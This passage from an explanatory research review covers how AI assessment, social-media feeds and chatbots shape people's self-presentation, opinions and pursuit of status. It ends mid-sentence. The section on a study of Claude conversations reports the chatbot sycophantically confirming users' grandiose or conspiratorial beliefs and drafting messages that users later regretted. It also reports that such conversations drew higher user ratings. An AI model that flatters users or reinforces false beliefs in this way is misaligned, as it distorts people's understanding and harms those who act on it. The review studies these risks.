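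The penalty can also cost workers money. In one experiment in *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025), 303 people set a fee for a graphic designer who expected to spend about an hour on an advertisement. They offered an average of $33 when told the designer would use AI and $47 when AI wasn't mentioned. A later version of the paper, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies with 4,956 people. In some of those studies, participants decided what real gig workers would earn. Kim and colleagues found that people paid less because they thought AI users deserved less of the credit.

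*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that people will give up some of their own resources to punish those who use language models. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people give less help to colleagues they see as dependent on AI.

Part of this may be a reasonable response to the problem with cover letters. An employer who used to treat a careful report as evidence of hard work has less reason to do so when AI wrote half of it. But a colleague's help weakens that evidence too, and people in Reif's second experiment judged getting help from a colleague less harshly than using AI.

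### Whether the penalty fades as AI use becomes normal

The best evidence that the penalty for using AI can fade comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. Nearly all the reviewers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves.

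The AI label made almost no difference to how competent the author seemed (−0.03 on a standardised scale, with a margin of error from −0.13 to +0.06). The seniority label had a larger effect, although it gave reviewers no new information about the code. They rated the author 0.18 higher when she was labelled senior, and also rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure.

Some reviewers may have overlooked the AI label. In their written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and 7 of 236 without it, so at least some had noticed, but the researchers didn't check whether everyone had. But an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company supports the researchers' interpretation. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that engineers there rated the author of identical code 9% less competent if they believed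 that person had used AI, and that the penalty was greater for women and older workers. According to Butler and colleagues, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not taken up AI themselves, and only 41% of the engineers had.

Widespread use of AI doesn't seem to end the penalty for using it, though. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, 94% of workers used AI at work. In a separate study in spring 2026, Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge an email summarising a business proposal. Those who learned that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend her for a prominent project, according to *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*.

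People whose workplaces celebrated AI barely penalized AI users for seeming lazy, and rated them as more efficient than colleagues who hadn't mentioned AI. Atlassian didn't randomly assign people to workplaces, so people who already liked AI may have been more likely to work there. Still, these results and Microsoft's suggest that colleagues' approval of AI matters more than how many of them use it. If approval spreads, people might start to display their AI use instead of hiding it.

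In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged fictional advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did. Younger participants penalised AI use more than older ones, so the penalty may not automatically fade with a new generation.

### Strategic display and changed preferences

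An applicant who calls herself analytical to please a machine may have changed only her belief about which answer will get her the job (p in the decision formula), which is strategic display. If her preferences had shifted, she would prefer an analytical approach for its own sake, and that preference should persist when nobody is assessing her.

Goergen and colleagues' results fit strategic display better. People stopped emphasising analysis when the researchers weakened their belief that the algorithm favoured it. In the two-stage study, some people were assessed by an AI in one stage and a human in the other, at least four days apart. They averaged 6.00 on the analytical scale with the AI and 5.52 with the human, and the order made no significant difference. People who faced the AI first emphasised analysis less when a human later assessed them, which is hard to explain if the first assessment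 had changed what they valued.

In the University of St.Gallen's statement *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis says, "We become what we believe AI wants to see," but the experiments show only that people present themselves that way for a few minutes.

Repeatedly displaying a trait might still change people. The jam tasting suggested that people partly infer their reasons from what they believe they have done, so someone who has described herself as analytical in fifty applications may come to believe it and take pride in it. Employers could strengthen the effect by hiring and promoting people for displaying the trait. Colleagues who watched those promotions might begin to admire and copy the trait, as they do with other marks of prestige.

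None of these studies tracked what people valued for long enough to show whether it changed lastingly. The experiments on captions, code and pay measured immediate responses. Galdin and Silbert's records cover three and a half years of proposals and prices, but they don't show what the applicants valued. In the two-stage study, some participants went from no assessment to an AI assessor, but none went from an AI assessor to no assessment, which would have shown whether any of the change remained after the assessment ended.

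A proper test would randomly assign applicants or employees to AI or human assessment for many months, then question them privately when nothing depended on their answers. Practice might make the AI group better at analytical work without making them care about it more, so researchers would also need to test whether people would give something up to do it, for example by accepting lower pay. They could also ask which colleagues people admired, since a trait can bring status even among people who don't want it for themselves.

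## Studies of recommenders, feeds and visible approval

Recommenders came into wide use long before chatbots, so researchers have had more time to study them and can often do so on real platforms. Most of these studies measure ratings, opinions or what people post. Some also bear on status, mainly by looking at likes, which are public signs of approval.

Early experiments tested whether a recommender's prediction of someone's taste can change what they say they like. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a television programme along with the rating a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give it. The researchers had altered these predictions, and people's own ratings moved towards the altered ones. Larger alterations moved them further, but the effect was weaker when people had reason to think the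 system unreliable. A later study by the same team found that altered recommendations also changed how much people would pay for songs, even if they had to listen to a sample first.

This looks like anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls her own answer towards it. Anchoring led students with high social security numbers to offer more for a keyboard. Suppose a woman who would normally give a comedy three stars sees a prediction of five and gives it four. If her taste had changed, she would also be more likely to pick a similar comedy a month later, with no prediction on the screen. Adomavicius and colleagues couldn't test this because they collected ratings and prices soon after showing the recommendation. Anchoring can still have lasting consequences, because the recommender stores her four stars as evidence of her taste and may offer her more comedies.

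### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In simulations, recommenders learn to shift users' tastes because researchers design the simulated users to have tastes that can shift. Field experiments test whether actual feeds shift people's tastes.

The largest of these studies took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For three months, some users had a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarisation (how much more warmly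 people feel towards their own party than towards the other one) did not change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the ranked feed but showed people less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, such sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. After the election, the researchers found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. A third experiment, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reduced the number of reshared posts and did not change attitudes either.

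Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

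Turning the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative. Those who switched to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views, although that part of the experiment included three times as many people. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

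In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the opposing political party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

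People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates have wide margins of error that only just exclude zero. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People with the calmer feed also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted.

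| Experiment | Platform | People | Length of change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | About 44,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
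| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days | About 2 degrees out of 100, in either direction |

### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference from the Meta studies to the accounts people start following while the algorithm is on. The algorithm showed their participants more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some people began to follow the accounts they discovered. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so someone who later turns the algorithm off still sees posts from the accounts they followed while it was on. The Meta experiments tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off or weakening it, after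 most users had used it for years.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. People who make that choice may react differently to a ranked feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a wish to control what one sees.

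The platforms also differ in how political they are. Political posts made up about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed in 2020, according to Nyhan and colleagues, while about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. The two teams defined political content differently, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. A change in ranking can therefore promote or demote more political posts on X than on Facebook.

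The results are also closer than they seem. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and turning on X's algorithm had an effect of about 0.12, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. The teams also measured different things. Affective polarisation stayed the same both in the Meta experiments and when people switched feeds on X. The opinions that changed on X were about current events, on which people may have had less settled views. Some of these opinions, such as whether an investigation is fair, are largely beliefs or judgements. The ranking of policy issues is closer to a preference, and it shifted by 0.11 standard deviations.

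None of these experiments could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A few thousand people switched to a chronological feed while millions of others kept writing posts for the ranked one. If ranking affects politics mainly by rewarding some kinds of posts, an experiment that changes only what a small group of readers sees would miss most of the effect.

The experiments didn't measure status, but the data from X suggest how a ranked feed could affect it. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and more of them came from entertainment accounts. Users who compare themselves with the people in their feed would therefore see much more popular people in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether users make this comparison and whether it makes them care more about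 popularity.

### The feed people get and the feed they say they want

Companies often defend ranked feeds by saying that users spend more time on them. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by their behaviour, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter in February 2023.

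Researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed). Users read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Their slight overall preference for the algorithm's choices therefore came from the nonpolitical tweets.

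The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier and more hostile to the opposing political side. They also made readers feel worse about that side, though the only evidence for this is what readers reported just after reading each tweet.

Milli and colleagues also collected the ten tweets each user had rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents was about as common in both sets. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore be more pleasant without being fairer. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real platform could perhaps find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

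*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using Schwartz's nineteen values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and scored the posts in their feeds for the same values. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that fitted them.

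Replies seem to explain the mismatch. People like posts they agree with but often reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to give them much more weight than likes. If a woman writes an angry reply to a post about immigration, the algorithm treats it as a sign that she wants more such posts. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

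These data come from autumn 2024, and X has changed since. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, told critics the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. He said giving far more weight to replies on friends' posts had cut rage-inducing content by an order of magnitude.

Three of the researchers write in Stuff, a technology magazine, that the values the algorithm promoted most were upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature. Neither list includes achievement or power, the two values that concern status. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which tests feeds that users can rank by their own values, suggests that engagement may favour individualistic values. The results from X don't fit that suggestion well, since Schwartz counts tradition,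 conformity and security among the values with a social focus.

Both studies describe a mismatch at one moment, and neither tested whether people's values drifted towards those in their feeds. Stated preferences are also not always a better guide than behaviour to what people want. Someone may say she wants less political anger because that sounds more respectable, but still enjoy it. However, a reply objecting to a post is clearly a poor sign that she wants more posts like it, and an algorithm that counts the reply as interest gets even her revealed preference wrong.

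### Likes as rewards for posting

A feed's ranking decides which posts people see, and the likes those posts collect may then affect what their writers do next. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, compared posting for likes with an animal pressing a lever for food. In theories of reward learning, the animal keeps a running average of its rewards and updates it after each one:

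new average = old average + α × (latest reward − old average),

where α is how quickly it learns. If a user has been averaging 10 likes, α is 0.1 and her latest post gets 30, her average rises to 12. The theory predicts that she will then wait less time before posting again, because each hour of silence now costs her more likes. She won't post constantly, because writing takes effort.

Lindström and colleagues found this pattern in more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. Popular users might post often for other reasons, such as having more to say. The team therefore also ran an online experiment with 176 people, which confirmed that likes themselves affected how soon people posted.

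Likes can also affect what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the result. Users also copied the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes made less difference, presumably because people could already see what their group expected.

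This fits the assumption behind the popularity trap, in which people post opinions that will win likes. But both studies measured only behaviour. A user whose outrage earns approval may become angrier, or she may learn to write angrily without feeling any angrier, like an applicant who calls herself analytical because a machine is assessing her. Likes may also change her beliefs about which subjects interest her readers.

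Which posts earn approval depends on the platform and on whether readers are liking or sharing. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, trained language models to predict which posts do well on X, Bluesky and Mastodon, after adjusting for the writer's audience size and the time of posting. On all three platforms, likes tended to go to personal, positive and friendly posts, but the kinds of posts people shared varied much more from platform to platform.

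| Platform | What sharing tends to reward |
|---|---|
| X | Insults, attacks on identity and toxicity, with a penalty for respect and nuance |
| Bluesky | Neutral language with less emotion |
| Mastodon | Reasoning, nuance and compassion |

Writers on X therefore have a reason to be warm if they want to be liked and some reason to be hostile if they want to be widely seen, so the same post may not earn both kinds of standing. Törnberg also had software rewrite political posts to raise their predicted success. The highest-scoring versions were more personal, more moralistic and less civil than the originals, and less faithful to their facts.

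Mastodon has no central recommender that maximises engagement, but the wording of a post still strongly predicted how much attention it got there. Readers alone can therefore create pressure to write for approval. The study doesn't show that anyone changed their writing to get attention. The communities on these platforms also differ, so X's users might bring their tastes with them if they moved to Mastodon.

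Likes also rank people publicly, and newcomers may use that ranking to decide whom to admire and copy. How well the ranking tracks merit could depend on the platform's design. In a simulation by Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, 2026), ranking posts by popularity made no difference on a platform divided into separate communities, like Reddit. On a platform where any post can reach anyone, like TikTok, it cut the share of posts that anybody saw from 16.9% to 0.2%. The posts that became popular were mostly those that happened to appear early, and their quality was close to random. In those conditions, popularity would be a poor guide to whom to learn from.

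### Hiding who liked a post

If people give likes partly to manage how others see them, hiding their names should change what they like. X made it possible to test this on 12 June 2024, when it began showing who had liked a post only to the post's author. For *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) collected 153,704 posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it.

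The researchers expected more likes for accounts that people might not want to be seen liking, such as those of politicians, extremists and sex workers. To account for general trends on X, they compared the change in likes for these risky accounts with the change for safer ones, such as those of singers and gamers.

The estimated effect was a 1% increase, with a margin of error from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. The researchers also compared likes with reposts of the same risky posts, because reposts remained public, and again found no significant effect. They describe the result as a true null effect, which is too strong because the first margin allows a rise of up to 4.4%. Still, a large hidden demand for embarrassing posts seems unlikely.

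X users in a survey of 203 said that privacy would make them a little more willing to like posts on controversial topics. For posts about abortion, average willingness rose from 35 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly half the participants first learned from the survey that likes had become private, so many users may never have adjusted to the change. Others may already have used anonymous accounts for likes they wanted to hide.

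The policy removed only one part of the competition for approval. Authors could still see who liked their posts, and likes still counted towards a post's ranking. People in the decal experiment also behaved much the same whether or not their usernames appeared beside their purchases. Both results suggest that hiding names has little effect while the scores remain.

### Platforms that users would pay to be rid of

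People may use a platform heavily and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than a thousand American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how the students would value an arrangement in which the others left too.

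| | Payment needed to leave alone | What students would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | Implied cost of being left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 | $87 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 | $57 |

The last column follows from the other two. Leaving TikTok by herself makes the average user $59 worse off than she is now, and having everyone leave makes her $28 better off. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is therefore $87 worse for her than being on a campus where nobody uses it. Much of the $59 a month reflects the value of avoiding a harm that the platform creates, so the first column alone overstates what TikTok is worth to each student.

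As in the game with the two watches, each student does best by joining the platform, although students as a group would be better off without it. Students who wanted the platform gone often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

Fear of missing out isn't always about status. A student who leaves a platform might miss party invitations and jokes, which she would value whatever her status, or she might worry that others will think less of her. The prices reflect both reasons without separating them. In separate surveys, Bursztyn and colleagues found that many owners of luxury brands would also prefer a world without those brands. Status is a much more likely reason for that preference.

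The $28 and $10 are less certain than the amounts for quitting alone, because few students had ever known a campus without these platforms and so had to guess what it would be like. The sums are also averages, and some students wanted to keep the platforms. Still, the study is the clearest evidence that people can use a feed heavily and, on reflection, wish to be without it. This can happen without any change in their tastes, because what people prefer to do depends on what they expect others to do.

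### Assistants that choose for people

Recommenders offer options, and some newer assistants also choose among them. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied whether such assistants make people's choices more conventional. They measured distinctiveness, which is how unpopular a person's chosen items are with everyone else, and diversity, which is how varied that person's choices are.

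One of their measures of diversity is normalised entropy:

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

where pᵢ is the share of her choices in category i and k is the number of categories. Someone who picks twelve films, three from each of four genres, scores 1. Someone who picks nine thrillers and one film from each of the other genres scores about 0.6, and someone who picks only thrillers scores 0.

The first study took pairs of Facebook pages that each of 1,000 users already followed and compared GPT-4o's choice from each pair with a random pick. A generic assistant, given no information about the user, favoured more popular pages (by 0.21 standard deviations). A personalised one, given a profile of the user, favoured them less (by 0.08) but narrowed the range of topics more. These effects are small, and the comparison is artificial because a random pick between two pages isn't a choice the user made.

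In the second study, 348 people made real choices, each picking 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person, with either no information about them or a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many standard deviations its choices differed from people's own.

| | Generic assistant | Personalised assistant |
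|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of categories | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Diversity of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic assistant's choices were far more conventional than people's own, though slightly more varied. The personalised assistant chose less popular items than people did, but from a somewhat narrower range of content. Matz told CBS News (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that language models predict what is most likely, which is "by definition" average. That describes the generic assistant well, but an assistant with a good profile predicts what is likely for one person, and so risks giving her more of the same. The personalised assistants narrowed people's choices further when the assistants picked items one at a time or worked from the person's earlier choices of films or books.

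Rearranging the options had much less effect. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT, but their choices were almost equally distinctive and varied. This suggests that handing over the choice changes what a person ends up with more than taking suggestions does. Ranking probably matters more in a feed, though, because people can look through 150 films but not everything posted on X.

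Matz and colleagues measured what the assistants chose, but did not track whether people watched the films or came to like them. A woman whose assistant always books popular restaurants might come to like them, or might get bored and start choosing for herself.

Her own taste could also stay the same while competition increased. If thousands of people's assistants try to book the same few popular restaurants, tables become harder to get, as Hirsch expected of any good whose supply can't grow. Unusual tastes would become rarer too, and some people might then value them more as a way to stand out.

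## Records of real chatbot use and surveys of users

In most of the studies so far, researchers decided what people would discuss with an AI system or which choices it would make for them. Records of everyday conversations show what people ask chatbots to do when nobody has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and supplied the data. Anthropic had a stake in the results, although outsiders could hardly have done the study without its help.

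### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This doesn't depend on how much money or freedom she has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values is empowered in this sense.

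Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about which other jobs would suit them. It might lead them to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment they really value. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged. The woman with the job offer might go through similar changes in belief, preference and behaviour. But a change in her preferences counts as disempowering only if it takes her away from her own values. If the conversation helped her admit that seniority had always mattered to her, the change wouldn't count.

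A transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are, and if people partly construct their preferences as they go, there may be no settled answer to find. The researchers therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation of a certain kind creates. Patients depend on doctors for both information and treatment, so doctors have the potential to override what patients want, even if most never do. The study looked for three kinds of potential:

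- Reality distortion: the chatbot may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or important, for example by asking again and again whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or messages that ought to express her values, for example by sending her partner texts that the chatbot wrote.

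### How often it happens

To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries written by software instead of the conversations themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each kind of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described what the user and the chatbot had done. The software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group without identifying anyone.

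| | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figures in Anthropic's own chart are slightly higher, between 5.6% and 9.5%. The rate for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, was close to zero. The rate for education and careers was also below 1%, but that category presumably includes a lot of homework and CV editing, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk of asking for advice on a job offer.

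Low rates can still add up to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The number of people affected is unknown because the researchers couldn't link conversations by the same user. A few heavy users might account for many of these conversations.

The rates are also rough. When a person rated 50 conversations by hand, Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, since "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Opus rated about 700 conversations, or 1 in 2,100, as having severe potential for value judgement distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550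 of the 700 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule out such a small error rate. The first screening also missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, which makes the rates too low.

### From potential to actual harm

To find actual harm, the software looked for users who expressed regret or said they had acted on a false belief. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and wishing they had trusted their intuition. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most still believed the theories, so they expressed no regret.

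These are users' own accounts, and nobody checked what happened outside the chat. Some people may have been about to end the relationship anyway.

The researchers found no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements, but they warn that their method could easily miss one, because a user would have to notice the change, regret it, and say so in the same conversation. It would miss the woman who became more ambitious over two years and was glad of it. For the other two kinds of harm, the researchers used a few clear examples to refine their instructions to the detection software. They couldn't find a clear example of a distorted value judgement, so they couldn't test whether the software would detect one. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence on whether values shift, because it measured them directly.

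### Grandiose identities and deference to a machine

Reality distortion usually came from Claude agreeing with users, and much less often from invented facts. In some of the most severe cases, users believed they were prophets, divine beings or "Galactic Commanders", and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users took each reply as further proof and made bolder claims, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges.

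Someone who claims to be a chosen one is claiming very high rank, so these cases resemble an extreme form of the inflated self-rankings found in experiments on sycophancy. But these are only beliefs about status, and a person who announces such an identity to friends is more likely to lose standing than gain it. The transcripts also can't show whether the beliefs would have grown as quickly without a chatbot, since many of these users may already have been unwell when they started.

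The instructions that the researchers gave to the rating software include more ordinary questions about rank. In one example, a user asks whether he is a genius, wants to know "my rank", and gets 94 out of 100. In another, a user asks whether he deserves to get into Cambridge. The instructions classify both as signs of value judgement distortion, but elsewhere they exclude questions such as "Am I smart?" The researchers didn't count requests for a ranking separately, so the study doesn't show how many people use a chatbot to find out how they rank.

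Some users deferred to Claude as a superior, which the researchers call authority projection. It was severe in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Most often, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor and gave it titles such as "Sensei". Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The mentor cases look like prestige, except that a machine receives the deference. Conversations with more authority projection contained more signs of actual harm, although distress could have caused both.

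Some of this deference was insincere, coming from role-play or from coding sessions in which the phrase "Problem solved, my master" kept appearing. The software also flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them master. Sharma and colleagues treat these conversations as classification errors, but suggest that they might inflate a user's sense of authority. An artificial servant of this kind resembles the artificial admirers proposed as a way to give everyone high status.

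### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers applied the same ratings to 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

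Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People can dislike a message they regret sending, but they can't object to a false belief until they discover that it is false. (Approval was also below average in conversations that the software marked as actual value distortion, so it did flag some in this sample, but the researchers had no confirmed example to check them against.)

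Part of the higher approval of risky conversations may come from timing, since they became more common as overall approval rose from 76% to 84%. The pattern held within each topic, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between personal advice and coding. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Training chatbots directly on these ratings could create an influence incentive. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, has the same bias. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude then gave 32 answers to each, and the reward model picked the best. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

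Some of the behavior counted as disempowering was mild. In one example, a tired man who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the chatbot to decide for him what to do first. An answer telling him to go and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave the same advice but left the decision to him scored −0.14. If these scores work like r in the formula for training on human comparisons, raters would prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Many people would agree with them, since telling a hungry man to eat hardly threatens his values.

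### Why the rate rose

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date, and Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models.

Users may also have trusted Claude with more personal problems as they grew used to it. Personal topics did become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so that can't be the whole explanation. A third possibility is that, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people submitted ratings to complain about failed tasks, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. The researchers can't separate these explanations, so a rise in this sample is weak evidence that chatbots are having more influence on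 people in general.

### Whether chatbots could lock in a whole population's views

The system that kept Bob a conspiracy theorist was locking in one person's outlook. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots could do something similar to a whole population. Chatbots learn from what people write, repeat it to other people, and then learn from what those people write. If users treat the chatbot's view as independent evidence, they count their own opinions twice.

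In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. They also report their beliefs to an AI, which combines them and sends back the result. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own. With N − 1 users, the group settles on a wrong answer if

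(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, the group eventually stops responding to new measurements if both weights are just above 0.1. Each time the confidence that people borrow from one another passes through the AI and back, it grows by 21% if both weights are 0.11 and shrinks by 19% if both are 0.09. Real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so confidence that grows by a fixed percentage eventually outweighs it.

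The result depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own views. It also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. An average of 100 people's early measurements could be close to the truth, even if the group then becomes far too sure of it. The model is about beliefs, because the unknown quantity is a fact. Extending it to preferences requires assuming that people treat what others want as evidence of what they should want.

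Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 agents, each run by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", run by the same model, whose only information was the agents' beliefs. On every topic, the agents' views converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the agents that the authority was an expert, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence or friends to talk to. People are rarely in these conditions, which make convergence very likely.

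### The fall in diversity in WildChat

The third part of the paper uses records of real conversations. WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, from a website that offered free access for about a year. The researchers extracted the ideas mentioned in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas in the same cluster. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Their main measure of diversity is

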